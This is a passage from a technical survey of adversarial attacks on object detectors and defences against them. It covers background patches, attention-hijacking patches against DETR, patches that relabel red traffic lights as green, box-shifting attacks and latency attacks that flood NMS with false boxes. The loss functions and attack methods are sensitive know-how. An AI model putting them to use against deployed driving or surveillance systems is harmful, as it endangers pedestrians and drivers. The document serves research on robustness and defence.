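under a wrong label. The experiment used a confidence threshold of 0.005, which this box clears. At a threshold of 0.25, the object could vanish altogether. Average precision for "person" falls by the same amount either way.

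Another of their experiments tested wrong labels directly. For each target class, they took 500 random images without any object of that class and relabelled every annotated object as the target. A working detector scores 0% on these false annotations. After 2,000 optimisation steps per image, mAP rose to 18.61%, with individual classes ranging from 11.99% for "bottle" to 28.64% for "person". False boxes in the corner cannot raise this score, because a box counts only if it fits a real object and carries the target label. However, the score is not the share of objects relabelled, and the patch may have covered part of an object in some images because they were chosen at random.

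The patch could also suppress objectness. An attack on that score alone, again with 2,000 steps per image, lowered mAP from 76.04% to 58.49%.

### Training a detector to rely less on context

If the attack exploits context, a detector that uses less of it should resist better. Saha and colleagues' main defence, Grad-defense, adds a term to the training loss that penalises dependence on anything outside an object's box. Let y be the confidence of a detection and Aₖ(i, j) the activation of channel k at position (i, j) in an intermediate layer. The sensitivity of the detection to that position, and its share of the total, are

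β(i, j) = Σₖ | ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j) |  and  β̂(i, j) = β(i, j) / Σ β

The extra loss for a detection with box B is

L = − Σ β̂(i, j), summed over the positions inside B

If 70% of the sensitivity lies inside the box, L is −0.7, and at 100% it reaches its minimum of −1. Unlike the network with 1 by 1 filters, this term adapts to the size of the object, so the detector can still use a large area for a large object.

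A simpler defence changes the training images. Saha and colleagues cut an annotated object out of one photograph, pasted it into another at the same position and blurred its edges. In such images, the object is hard to predict from its surroundings. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the detector on images containing attack patches. The table gives mAP in per cent, with universal patches optimised separately against each detector.

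| Detector | No patch | With patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Grad-defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Out-of-context training images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Filters of 1 by 1 after layer 16 | 59.55 | 59.57 | none |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.46 |

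Grad-defense raised the detector's score under attack by 8.6 points and lowered its score without a patch by less than one point. Out-of-context images made the detector less sensitive to the patch but lowered its clean accuracy by 11 points, so it still scored lower under attack than with Grad-defense. Adversarial training did worse than no defence, even in the version with 2,000 steps, which took almost six days of computing.

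Grad-defense leaves more than half of the original drop. This may be because it limits derivatives, which describe the response to small changes, while a patch makes large changes.

Two less demanding defences failed once the attacker took them into account. A separate network detected patches with 98.27% accuracy. When Saha and colleagues added a term to the patch's objective for fooling this network, the network's accuracy on attacked images fell to 5.54%, and YOLOv2's mAP was 57.66%, nearly as low as with the original patch. Blurring the image raised mAP from 56.24% to 71.53%, but a patch optimised with the blur in place lowered it to 53.25%.

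### Faint patches in the background

Other detectors have the same weakness. Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, attacked thirteen of them on 2,000 COCO images. They altered pixels in small background patches around the objects, choosing new patches for each image and keeping them away from the objects by at least a fifth of the largest object's longer side. The changes were too faint for people to notice, and a printed sticker would not reproduce them.

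Li and colleagues wrote three loss terms and tested them separately and together. The first raises the score of the strongest wrong class for boxes on real objects, counting "background" as a class. The second pushes the position and size of those boxes away from the correct values. The third raises the score of an object class for boxes that overlap a patch but no real object. For Faster R-CNN, they attacked the RPN, which distinguishes only object from background. The table gives mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for four of the detectors.

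| Detector and backbone | No patch | Random noise | Wrong class | Shifted boxes | False boxes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet152 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

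With ResNet152, disturbing the class scores of real objects lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 31.7 points, while creating false boxes lowered it by 14.0. For YOLOv2, the drops were 10.9 points from disturbed class scores and 23.0 from false boxes. A low mAP can therefore result mainly from lost objects in one detector and from false boxes in another. The two effects are not fully separated, because a patch that creates a false box may also disturb real objects nearby.

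The results at a stricter IoU threshold of 0.7 suggest that the boxes did move. With ResNet152, the box-shifting loss reduced mAP to 27.2% at this threshold, compared with 30.1% for the class loss, although it had been the weaker of the two at 0.5. At 0.5, the box-shifting loss removed on average about 29% of the mAP of the two-stage detectors and 30% of that of the one-stage detectors, on which Li and colleagues had allowed stronger noise. These figures hardly support their view that two-stage detectors resist shifting better because the second stage corrects the edges again.

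Li and colleagues also aimed the false-box term at the single class "person". The mAP of eight one-stage detectors fell by only about 8% of its value, compared with 38% when the false boxes could have any class. They conclude that the targeted version is harder, but the mAP results don't show this, because false boxes of a single class can lower mAP by at most 1.25 points on COCO. YOLOv2 lost 7.9 points in this test, so the patches must also have harmed other classes.

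Patches optimised on one detector had little effect on others. Those made for Faster R-CNN with ResNet152 lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with ResNet101 from 66.0% to 59.5%, but lowered YOLOv3's score only from 49.0% to 48.8%.

### Distance, size and viewing conditions

If a patch acts through the receptive field, its effect should weaken as it moves away from the object, even while it remains inside the theoretical field. The 2018 version of *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* confirms this for five versions of Faster R-CNN, using an attack that leaves out false boxes. In one example, a person the detector had missed gradually reappeared as the distance grew from 0.2 to 0.6 times the length of the object's longest side.

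Detection of small objects was much easier to disrupt. With VGG16, the attack reduced mAP from 19.5% to 4.4% for the smallest quarter of object sizes and from 64.1% to 60.7% for the largest. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the filters have a fixed size, so the detector takes in more background relative to a small object.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) took a patch made for YOLOv3 with Lee and Kolter's method, digitally inserted it at many positions in one indoor scene, and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in a tennis racket at each position. The patch lowered this confidence at close range but lost its effect when its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's box. False boxes on the patch cannot explain the drop, because a box's confidence does not depend on its rank among the boxes.

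The 400-pixel limit depends on the patch's size, the image resolution and the object. Schack and colleagues' main camera recorded 720p video, with frames 1,280 pixels wide, so 400 pixels is a little under a third of the frame's width. They found the racket hard to hide and suspect the reason is that the COCO training data contains about 5,000 rackets but over 250,000 people.

They then printed the patch and varied the conditions in front of the camera, this time scoring the whole scene by mAP:

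- Larger patches worked better, over a range from 10% to 30% of the image width. The digital patch was stronger than the printed one.
- The patch tolerated rotations of up to about 40 degrees around the x and y axes, but failed beyond 20 degrees around the z axis (presumably the line from the camera to the patch).
- With the camera's exposure fixed, bright light washed out the printed patch and detection returned to its normal level. Dim light made little difference. The digital patch worked at every brightness.
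- Under coloured light with a hue between 200 and 300 degrees, the printed patch failed, while the digital version weakened only slightly, and at other hues. In one matched pair of images, mAP was 0.4 with the physical light and 0.14 with its digital imitation.

Simulating such changes can therefore overstate a patch's reliability. The scene contained only seven objects, all indoors, so the patch may fail at different angles and light levels in other scenes.

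Even a small change of position can defeat a patch that the attacker optimised for one place. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, attacked YOLOv3's objectness and compared each attacked image with one that had a plain white patch in the same position. They define the success rate as

mean over images of  max( 0, 1 − N_adv / N_white )

where N_adv and N_white are the numbers of objects detected with the adversarial and the white patch. The comparison accounts for objects that any patch would have covered. False boxes count against the attack here, whereas in mAP they count in its favour.

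Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimised a patch of 100 by 100 pixels for the centre of the image, and it reached a rate of 95%. When they shifted it by a single pixel, the rate fell to about 18%. Varying the position randomly within each batch of images during optimisation raised the average to 73.5%. Saha and colleagues also used a fixed position, so their 20-point drop may not hold if the camera moves even slightly. However, the patches of Pavlitskaya and colleagues could overlap objects, so their rates do not measure only the effect of patches placed away from objects.

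### Textures that fill the background

An attacker can avoid the distance limit by surrounding the object. In *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose an adversarial background as an alternative to pasting patches onto objects one by one, which is difficult when the objects have complex shapes. *Attack Anything* (2024) extends the idea to a range of objects, models and tasks, with digital and physical tests and both white-box and black-box attacks. In practice, people can easily see such patterns. In *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues address this problem for aerial images, putting somewhat less emphasis on attack strength to make the background less conspicuous.

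*Adversarial Background*, a 2025 poster by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, applies one adversarial texture to the full scene. In simulation, the texture lowered YOLOv5s's recall for people by 43 percentage points, and by 35 points even with ObjectSeeker, a defence against patches that hide objects. False boxes cannot lower recall directly. When the researchers displayed the attack on a 70-inch monitor, it prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

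This is strong evidence that changing only the surroundings can hide a person, but weak evidence about the effect of a small patch some distance away, because a full-scene texture can border the person on every side and cover far more of the receptive field than a sticker in the corner. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (Lin et al., 2024) instead uses an inconspicuous pattern outside the object's box and reports high performance in digital and physical tests. Both methods aim to make the object undetectable, so Saha and colleagues' test on relabelled images remains the more direct evidence on whether a distant patch can cause wrong labels.

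### Attacks through attention

DETR removes the distance limit in a different way. Behind its convolutional backbone, a transformer treats each position of the feature map as a token and gives it a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The weight that token j gives to token i is

w(j, i) = exp( b(j, i) ) / Σₘ exp( b(j, m) ),  with  b(j, i) = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d

where q is the query, k the key and d their length. The transformer then averages the values of all tokens with these weights. Distance does not appear in the formula, and since the weights add up to 1, a token that attracts more weight leaves less for the others. Suppose that there are 625 tokens and that b is 0 for all except one on the patch. If b is 6.4 for that token, it receives about half of the weight, and if b is 11, about 99%.

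*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that a patch can create such a token. Queries tend to lie close together in one cluster and keys in another, so moving a single key towards the queries makes it the best match for most of them. An ordinary attack on the detector's output makes little use of this, because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. The paper's attack, Attention-Fool, therefore directly raises the average of b over all queries, before the exponential function flattens the gradient.

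Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 100 COCO images, enlarged to at least 800 pixels on the shorter side. They placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels near the top left corner, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image. The loss on DETR's output pushed every prediction towards "no object". To exclude local effects, they ignored any ground-truth or predicted box with more than half its area on the patch. The table gives mAP in per cent for DETR with two backbones, each with an ordinary and a finer feature map.

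| Objective of the patch | ResNet50 | ResNet50, finer map | ResNet101 | ResNet101, finer map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| Output only | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| Output and attention | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
| Attention only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |

The bottom row tests the attention objective alone. This objective contains nothing about boxes or labels, yet it reduced mAP to 2.05% with ResNet101. The larger patch on YOLOv2 covered nine times as much of the picture but lowered the score by about 20 points. The detectors and datasets differ, but the gap fits the idea that global attention spreads a local disturbance further than convolutions do. With ResNet50 and a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, the attention objective gave no advantage over the output objective (42.19% compared with 42.08%), so the weakness varies between versions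 of DETR. The attacks were white-box and kept the patch in a fixed position.

Many later detectors use deformable attention, which blocks this attack. In Deformable DETR, each query draws on only a few points, for example four, and predicts their locations from its own features, so no single token is available to all queries. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found that patches of the Attention-Fool kind hardly lowered Deformable DETR's average precision. They then optimised a patch to move the predicted points towards a chosen location, where a second patch disrupted detection. Together the two patches covered less than 0.4% of the image and reduced average precision to 0%.

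That figure calls for some caution because Alam and colleagues tested on 40 images and set no limit on the noise they added inside the patches, so the patches may have contained pixel values that no camera could record, as in DPatch. In a second experiment, they attacked a detector that merges the views of seven cameras. Patches visible to only some of the cameras reduced a combined accuracy score to 0%. Their example images show people the detector missed as well as false detections, but neither this score nor average precision distinguishes between these errors.

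More recent work uses perturbations without a patch. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) says that existing attacks struggle against transformer-based detectors. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks the attention weights with changes too faint to notice. Its objective applies to both global and deformable attention because it does not rely on drawing queries to a token on a patch.

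## Digital experiments that change an object's label or move its box

A detector can find an object and still report it wrongly, for example by labelling a car as a truck or placing it half a metre too far to the left. Saha and colleagues showed, in a test on relabelled images, that a patch in the corner can cause some wrong labels. But most experiments on such errors have used faint noise spread over the whole image, and only a few have used patches.

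### What a wrong label requires

A relabelling attack has to lower the correct class's score and raise a wrong one's while keeping objectness high. Suppose a YOLOv2 candidate has an objectness of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. The wrong class needs a probability of at least 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 to be reported. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, this leaves at most 0.44 for the correct class, whose score falls below the threshold.

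That deals with one candidate, but many usually cover the same object. Suppose 20 candidates cover a car and the attack changes 19 of them to "truck", while the last stays "car" with a score of 0.6. Class-by-class NMS then leaves both a truck and a car in the same place. Some detectors instead run NMS across all classes and keep the highest-scoring box, so a single "car" box at 0.9 would delete every overlapping "truck" box at 0.8. The attacker's loss therefore has to cover all the candidates on the object.

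### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed their attack on Faster R-CNN around this requirement. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) adds noise to the full image and does not use a patch. For each proposal tₙ with the correct class lₙ, it picks a wrong class l′ₙ at random and minimises

L = Σₙ [ f( lₙ, tₙ ) − f( l′ₙ, tₙ ) ]

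where f(c, t) is the score of class c for proposal t before the detector converts scores to probabilities. A proposal that scores 8 for "dog" and 3 for "train" adds 5 to the loss. Once its contribution is negative, "train" outranks "dog".

At each step, DAG sums the gradients of only the proposals that the detector still labels correctly. It stops when none are left or after 150 steps. On average it took 41 to 47 steps, depending on the backbone.

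The noise also changes which regions the RPN proposes. Xie and colleagues found that if they attacked only the usual 300 or so proposals, the detector could pick new ones in the altered image and label those correctly. They therefore raised the NMS limit in the RPN from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the noise, which left about 3,000 proposals per image. Most possible proposals then lay within a few pixels of one that DAG had already attacked, and the wrong labels carried over to new proposals.

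On PASCAL VOC, the noise lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with the VGG16 backbone from 69.14% to 5.92%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the noise, mAP was 68.68%, so the damage came from the noise's pattern, not its amount. Noise computed on a detector with a different backbone, ZFNet, lowered mAP only to 66.01%.

These results show that the detector failed, but not that it reported the labels DAG had picked at random. DAG stops working on a proposal as soon as its label is wrong, even if that label is not the one DAG picked. The picked label can also be "background", in which case the object should vanish.

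### TOG and the success rate for wrong labels

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, introduced a family of attacks that can aim for a particular kind of error. Like DPatch, TOG (targeted objectness gradient) reuses the detector's own training loss with a false ground truth. To relabel objects, it takes the list of boxes that the detector reports for the clean image, keeps their positions and replaces their labels. With O* as this edited list, each step is

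x′ ← Π ( x′ − α · sign( ∇ L( x′, O* ) ) )

The operation Π keeps every pixel within 0.031 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The loss still includes the objectness and box terms, so it rises if an object's objectness score falls or its box moves. TOG alters the full image and computes new noise for each image in ten steps.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper from the group, compares three attack goals on the same detectors. The noise lowers the detector's objectness scores to make objects vanish and raises them to create false ones. For wrong labels, the group targeted either the most likely or the least likely wrong class for each object. The table gives mAP in per cent on PASCAL VOC and includes SSD, another one-stage detector.

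| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | False objects | Most likely wrong label | Least likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD, 300 pixels | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD, 512 pixels | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |

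All the attacks sharply lower the score, so Chow and colleagues also defined a success rate for relabelling to tell the errors apart. This rate is the share of objects detected in the clean image that, after the attack, get the target label in a box whose IoU with the original box is high enough.

This definition doesn't require the correct label to disappear, so a car reported as both "car" and "truck" would count as a success. That probably didn't happen often, because they also found that at every confidence threshold, the detectors reported almost as many objects under the relabelling attacks as without an attack. If many correct boxes had survived next to wrong ones, the number would have gone up.

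### From noise to patches

Noise over the full image can act directly on every candidate on an object, whereas a patch has to affect them all from one place. But resizing the image can undo much of the noise's effect. Chow and colleagues computed DAG noise for images of 600 by 600 pixels and reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to about 3%. When they shrank the attacked images to 500 by 500 pixels, mAP rose to 46.58%, and at 300 by 300 it was 62.89%, close to the clean score of 65.33%. An attack that fails when the image is resized is unlikely to work when the camera's distance changes.

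In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, Li and Shafto (2024) altered one object in a COCO image to disrupt the detection of another that did not overlap it. They give the example of a sticker on a bench that makes a car miss a stop sign, which would let the attacker deny intent. In their main experiment, the altered object's pixels could take any valid value, so the object was in effect an off-object patch, optimised separately for each image. They tested TOG's vanishing and relabelling attacks on five detectors, with 4,000 images for each combination.

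Vanishing succeeded significantly more often than relabelling on all five detectors. Li and Shafto had predicted this because "background" covers everything without a label in COCO, and so takes up a large part of the space of possible inputs. Success rates depended heavily on the conditions. When the target had a confidence below 0.5 and the altered object was large and close to it, either attack succeeded in over 90% of images on YOLOv3 and over 70% on SSD. The rates for relabelling seem to include any disruption of the target, since one of the paper's examples of success is a relabelling attack after which a person vanished. The share of objects that received the intended label may therefore be lower.

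Work on traffic lights has since produced true relabelling patches. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, tried to make YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 report red lights as green. They point out that a car with a stored map of traffic lights can cope with a missing light, which makes a wrong colour the more realistic threat. They placed a patch directly under each light, two to three times as wide as the light's box. The patch is universal and minimises

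L = α · L_class + β · L_box + γ · L_smooth + δ · L_green

The first two terms are YOLO's own losses, computed with "green" as the target label and the box's position unchanged. The third favours smooth colour transitions, and the last penalises green pixels, because the detector might otherwise report a green light on the patch itself.

In the digital tests, the class and smoothness terms were enough to flip the label reliably without creating phantom lights. This worked best on a dataset with four classes. On two others, with 7 and 16 classes, the detectors missed some lights and reported some phantom lights on the patch. Pavlitska and colleagues give example images but no success rates. The examples show that a patch beside an object can flip its label on fairly recent detectors, but not how often this happens.

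In one setting, the black-box patches in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* removed the highest-confidence class from the detector's output for 77.5% of images, after a median of 49 queries to the detector. This figure doesn't separate objects that vanished from objects whose label changed.

For detectors of the DETR type, relabelling should in principle take fewer changes, because each object has one query instead of many overlapping proposals. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) applied standard noise attacks to several DETR variants and found them vulnerable. The noise transferred well between the variants but had limited effect on Faster R-CNN. According to *Corrupting Attention*, attacks designed for convolutional detectors also transfer poorly to transformers. These experiments do not settle whether relabelling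 is easier, because a general loss of accuracy does not show how often a DETR model keeps the box and changes only the label.

### Why some target classes are easier

The distance between two classes in the detector's scores gives a first estimate of how hard it is to swap them. Suppose that a box has a probability of 0.90 for "car", 0.08 for "truck" and 0.0001 for "cake". In terms of DAG's loss, the gaps that the attack must close are

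ln( 0.90 / 0.08 ) ≈ 2.4 for "truck"  and  ln( 0.90 / 0.0001 ) ≈ 9.1 for "cake"

The TOG experiments fit this estimate. A large share of objects took the intended label when the target was the most likely wrong class, but fewer than 80% did when it was the least likely class, although nearly all of those objects received some wrong label. Mean average precision was still lower with the least likely class on every detector, so an attack aimed at an unlikely class may do damage even if the detector never assigns that class.

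Li and Shafto found no such pattern. After they accounted for the confidence of the original label, a higher initial probability for the intended class made relabelling more successful on RetinaNet and less successful on YOLOv3, but made no difference on the other three detectors. Their success rates may include vanished objects, which would make the effect harder to detect. The initial gap also doesn't measure how strongly the permitted pixels can change each score.

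For an attacker, the easiest wrong label may be of little use. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a parked car, displayed patches on them and filmed the car along a quarter circle. YOLOv2 failed to report a car in 80% of the video frames. But in some of those frames it reported a bus or a truck, and a driving system would probably react to these much as it does to a car. Hoory and colleagues therefore added the related classes to the loss:

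J = α · TV(p) + Σ L( f(xₚ), y ), summed over y = car, bus, truck

Here TV(p) measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels of patch p differ, xₚ is the image with the patch, and L is the score for class y, which the patch should lower. With the new patches, the detector reported no car, bus or truck in 72% of frames. Most of the wrong labels were "cake", "boat", "person" and "traffic light".

The 72% figure uses a stricter definition of success than the 80% figure, so the drop does not show how much the extra requirement weakened the attack. Hoory and colleagues do not give the share of frames in which the original patches avoided all three classes. The attack also only rules out some labels and does not determine the final one.

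They also pasted patches into an image digitally to see how each loss changed YOLOv2's output. A loss on the class score alone left objectness intact, and the detector drew a box around a car and labelled it "person". A loss on objectness made all objects disappear from the output. A third loss minimised the product of the two scores and, to their surprise, mostly lowered the class score. They conclude that the class score was easier to reduce.

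A patch aimed at one class can also affect similar classes. Pavlitska and colleagues optimised a patch to turn red arrows into green ones, but it changed the labels of other green arrows too. They attribute this to the similarity of the symbols.

Size and shape matter mainly when the false label belongs to the patch itself, as in *DPatch*, where "tv" was a much easier target than "bike". *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* reports that patches overlapping a product produced false boxes about as large as the product, whereas the size of a background patch limited the size of its boxes. A relabelling attack avoids this limit because the real object already has a box of plausible size.

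### Attacks on the box corrections

To move a box, an attacker can target the four corrections that turn an anchor into a proposal. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, did this in the RPN of Faster R-CNN, again with noise over the full image. Their attack, RAP, minimises the sum of two losses:

L_label = Σⱼ zⱼ · log( sⱼ )

L_shape = Σⱼ zⱼ · [ (dxⱼ − τ)² + (dyⱼ − τ)² + (dwⱼ − τ)² + (dhⱼ − τ)² ]

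Here sⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j. The factor zⱼ is 1 for good proposals, which overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and score above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The first loss lowers the scores of good proposals. The second pushes their box corrections towards a large false value τ, which moves the boxes down and to the right and enlarges them. Since the RPN multiplies dx by the anchor's width, adding 0.5 to dx shifts the proposal by half that width. Adding 0.7 to dw doubles the proposal's width, because exp(0.7) ≈ 2.

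Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000, far beyond any real correction. The derivative of the shape loss with respect to dx is 2(dx − τ), so it stays near −200,000 for any realistic dx. The derivative of log(s) is 1/s, at most 2.5 for scores above 0.4. If the published settings are complete, the shape loss almost entirely determined the direction of each step. The paper never tests the two losses separately, so its results can't confirm this.

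RAP lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG16 from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 47.3% to 3.1% at 0.7. Too few correct detections remained for this comparison to be of much use in judging whether boxes shifted. A black-box test on R-FCN, another two-stage detector, is more informative. Noise combined from five other detectors reduced R-FCN's mAP from 60.1% to 47.0% at the 0.5 threshold, a relative loss of 22%, and from 50.0% to 35.9% at 0.7, a relative loss of 28%. The larger loss at the stricter threshold suggests that some boxes stayed on their objects but fitted them less well. In one picture, the detector still gives the correct label but draws a box of the wrong shape.

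*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* tested a box loss by itself, using faint background patches, and is the clearer evidence that boxes can move. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) uses a related loss for camouflage patterns. This loss multiplies the distance between each proposal's coordinates and a false target by the proposal's confidence score. Lowering the score also reduces the loss, so the optimiser can hide the object instead of moving its box.

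### How far a box can move before it counts as wrong

Suppose that a box of width w and height h moves sideways by s, with s smaller than w. The two boxes share an area of (w − s) · h and together cover (w + s) · h. The height cancels out:

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

Solving for the shift at which the IoU falls to a threshold t gives

s / w = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift that still counts as correct |
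|---|---|
| 0.3 (Li and Shafto) | 54% of the width |
| 0.5 (PASCAL VOC) | 33% |
| 0.7 (the stricter of RAP's two) | 18% |
| 0.95 (the strictest used by COCO) | 2.6% |

Shifting a box sideways by one third of its width lowers the IoU to 0.5, and a larger shift makes the box count as a false positive and the object as missed. If the box also moves vertically, a shift of 18% in each dimension is enough. Doubling the width of a box while keeping it centred also lowers the IoU to 0.5.

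Box shifts that score the same on a benchmark may not be equally dangerous. IoU measures displacement relative to the size of the box, while a driving system needs positions in metres. A shift of one third of the box's width is about 17 centimetres for a pedestrian half a metre wide and about 83 centimetres for a truck 2.5 metres wide. IoU is also the same whether the box moves left or right, but moving a parked car's box into the lane could cause needless braking, and moving a pedestrian's box out of the lane could cause a collision.

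If a system estimates distance from the size of the box, the estimate for an object of known height is inversely proportional to the height of its box in pixels. Doubling the box's height would halve the estimated distance, and halving the height would double it. Either altered box has an IoU of 0.5 with the correct box if the width stays the same and one of the two lies inside the other, but only the shorter box could delay braking. A tracker that links boxes across frames may smooth out a brief shift or carry it into later frames.

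## Digital experiments that flood detectors with false boxes to slow them down

False boxes can do harm even if the detector deletes them, because deleting them takes time. Latency attacks make the detector produce thousands of candidate boxes per frame, so its output may arrive too late for a car or robot to act on.

The neural network itself is a poor target for such an attack because YOLO does the same number of multiplications for every image of a given size. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) first tried to slow the network with inputs that activate as many neurons as possible, but this failed because most of YOLO's activations are already non-zero on ordinary images. They then targeted NMS, whose workload depends on how many candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold.

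### Why false boxes cost time

The cost of greedy NMS depends on how many boxes each round deletes. If all n boxes are identical, the first round deletes the rest after n − 1 comparisons. If no two boxes overlap, every round removes only one box, and the total is

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

Shapira and colleagues call this worst case factorial, but the sum is quadratic.

An attack called Groundswell shows how far the number of comparisons and the measured time can diverge. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, report that it raised the number of candidates on YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, from 101 to about 19,000. The numbers of pairs are

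101 × 100 / 2 = 5,050  and  19,000 × 18,999 / 2 ≈ 180 million

The number of pairs grew by a factor of about 36,000, but the time per image rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7. Much of the original 15.2 milliseconds must have gone into the network's fixed work, and graphics processors (GPUs) compare many pairs at once. The extra 26.2 milliseconds, spread over 180 million pairs, come to about 0.15 nanoseconds each. At that rate, the original 5,050 pairs would take less than a thousandth of a millisecond, far less than the overhead of starting the computation. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes NMS time as constant up to a certain number of candidates and quadratic above it.

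Pruning also saves work, because a deleted box needs no further comparisons. It saves less in the common GPU implementation, which computes the overlap of every pair before deleting any boxes.

Finally, the detector's architecture limits the number of candidates. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5 predicts three boxes per cell on grids of 80, 40 and 20 cells a side, which gives 25,200 candidates and at most 317 million pairs. YOLOv8 predicts one box per cell, which gives 8,400 candidates and at most 35 million pairs. According to Gu and colleagues, the Ultralytics implementation of YOLO also limits the input to NMS to 30,000 candidates, more than either model produces at this image size, and by default reports at most 300 boxes. The 300-box limit applies after NMS, so it does not reduce the computation NMS requires.

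### Daedalus: small boxes that survive

The first attack on NMS, *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019), was designed to reduce accuracy. It shrinks the boxes so that as many false ones as possible remain in the final list. For example, if two boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally high, and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and an NMS limit of 0.5 removes one of them. If both shrink to a width of 40 pixels around the same centres, their IoU falls to 20/60, or 0.33, and both remain.

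Wang and colleagues compared three losses. All of them push the candidates' scores towards 1. The first also penalises the IoU of every pair of boxes, and the second penalises large boxes and centres that lie close together. The third only penalises size:

f₃ = mean of [ (s − 1)² + ( w · h / (W · H) )² ]

Here s is a candidate's objectness multiplied by its highest class probability, w and h are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The mean runs over all candidates of the classes under attack. This simplest loss took 1,337 seconds per image, compared with 2,376 for the version with pairwise IoU. When Wang and colleagues required the loss to fall by 70%, the simplest loss succeeded on seven of ten images and the pairwise version on two.

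The experiments tested the attack on YOLOv3 with images of 416 by 416 pixels, for which the detector produces 10,647 candidate boxes each. On 100 COCO images, the number of boxes in the final output rose from 812 to 286,469, or about 2,900 per image, which is more than a quarter of the candidates. Mean average precision fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%, depending on the settings. Soft-NMS did not help, and false-positive rates with it reached 100%.

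*Daedalus* measures false positives and accuracy but not speed, although so many surviving boxes should increase the load on NMS. The attack takes more than 20 minutes to compute new noise for each image, so it could not keep up with a live camera.

### Phantom Sponges: one perturbation for every frame

Shapira and colleagues turned the flood into a timing attack. They optimised a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that an attacker with access to the video stream can add to every frame. The pattern should slow the detector down while leaving real objects detectable, and its loss has three terms:

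L = λ₁ · L_objects + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_keep

L_objects = (1/N) · Σ ( T − sᵢ ), summed over the candidates still below the threshold T

L_area = mean of wᵢ · hᵢ over the candidates above it

L_keep = mean over the original detections of ( 1 − highest IoU with any box in the new output )

N is the total number of candidates, and T was 0.25. A candidate with a score of 0.05 adds 0.20 to the sum in the first term. Once its score passes 0.25, it adds nothing, so the optimiser then raises the scores of other candidates. The second term shrinks the boxes, as in Daedalus. The third term keeps a box near each object that the detector found in the clean image.

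The score sᵢ refers to one chosen class, "car" in most of the experiments. Using a single class matters if NMS runs on each class separately, because if 19,000 candidates were spread evenly over the 80 COCO classes, NMS would compare only about 2.2 million pairs instead of 180 million. This saving is lost with a common shortcut that adds a different offset to the coordinates of each class, so that boxes of different classes never overlap, and then runs NMS once on all the boxes. With this version, the choice of class made little difference to the time.

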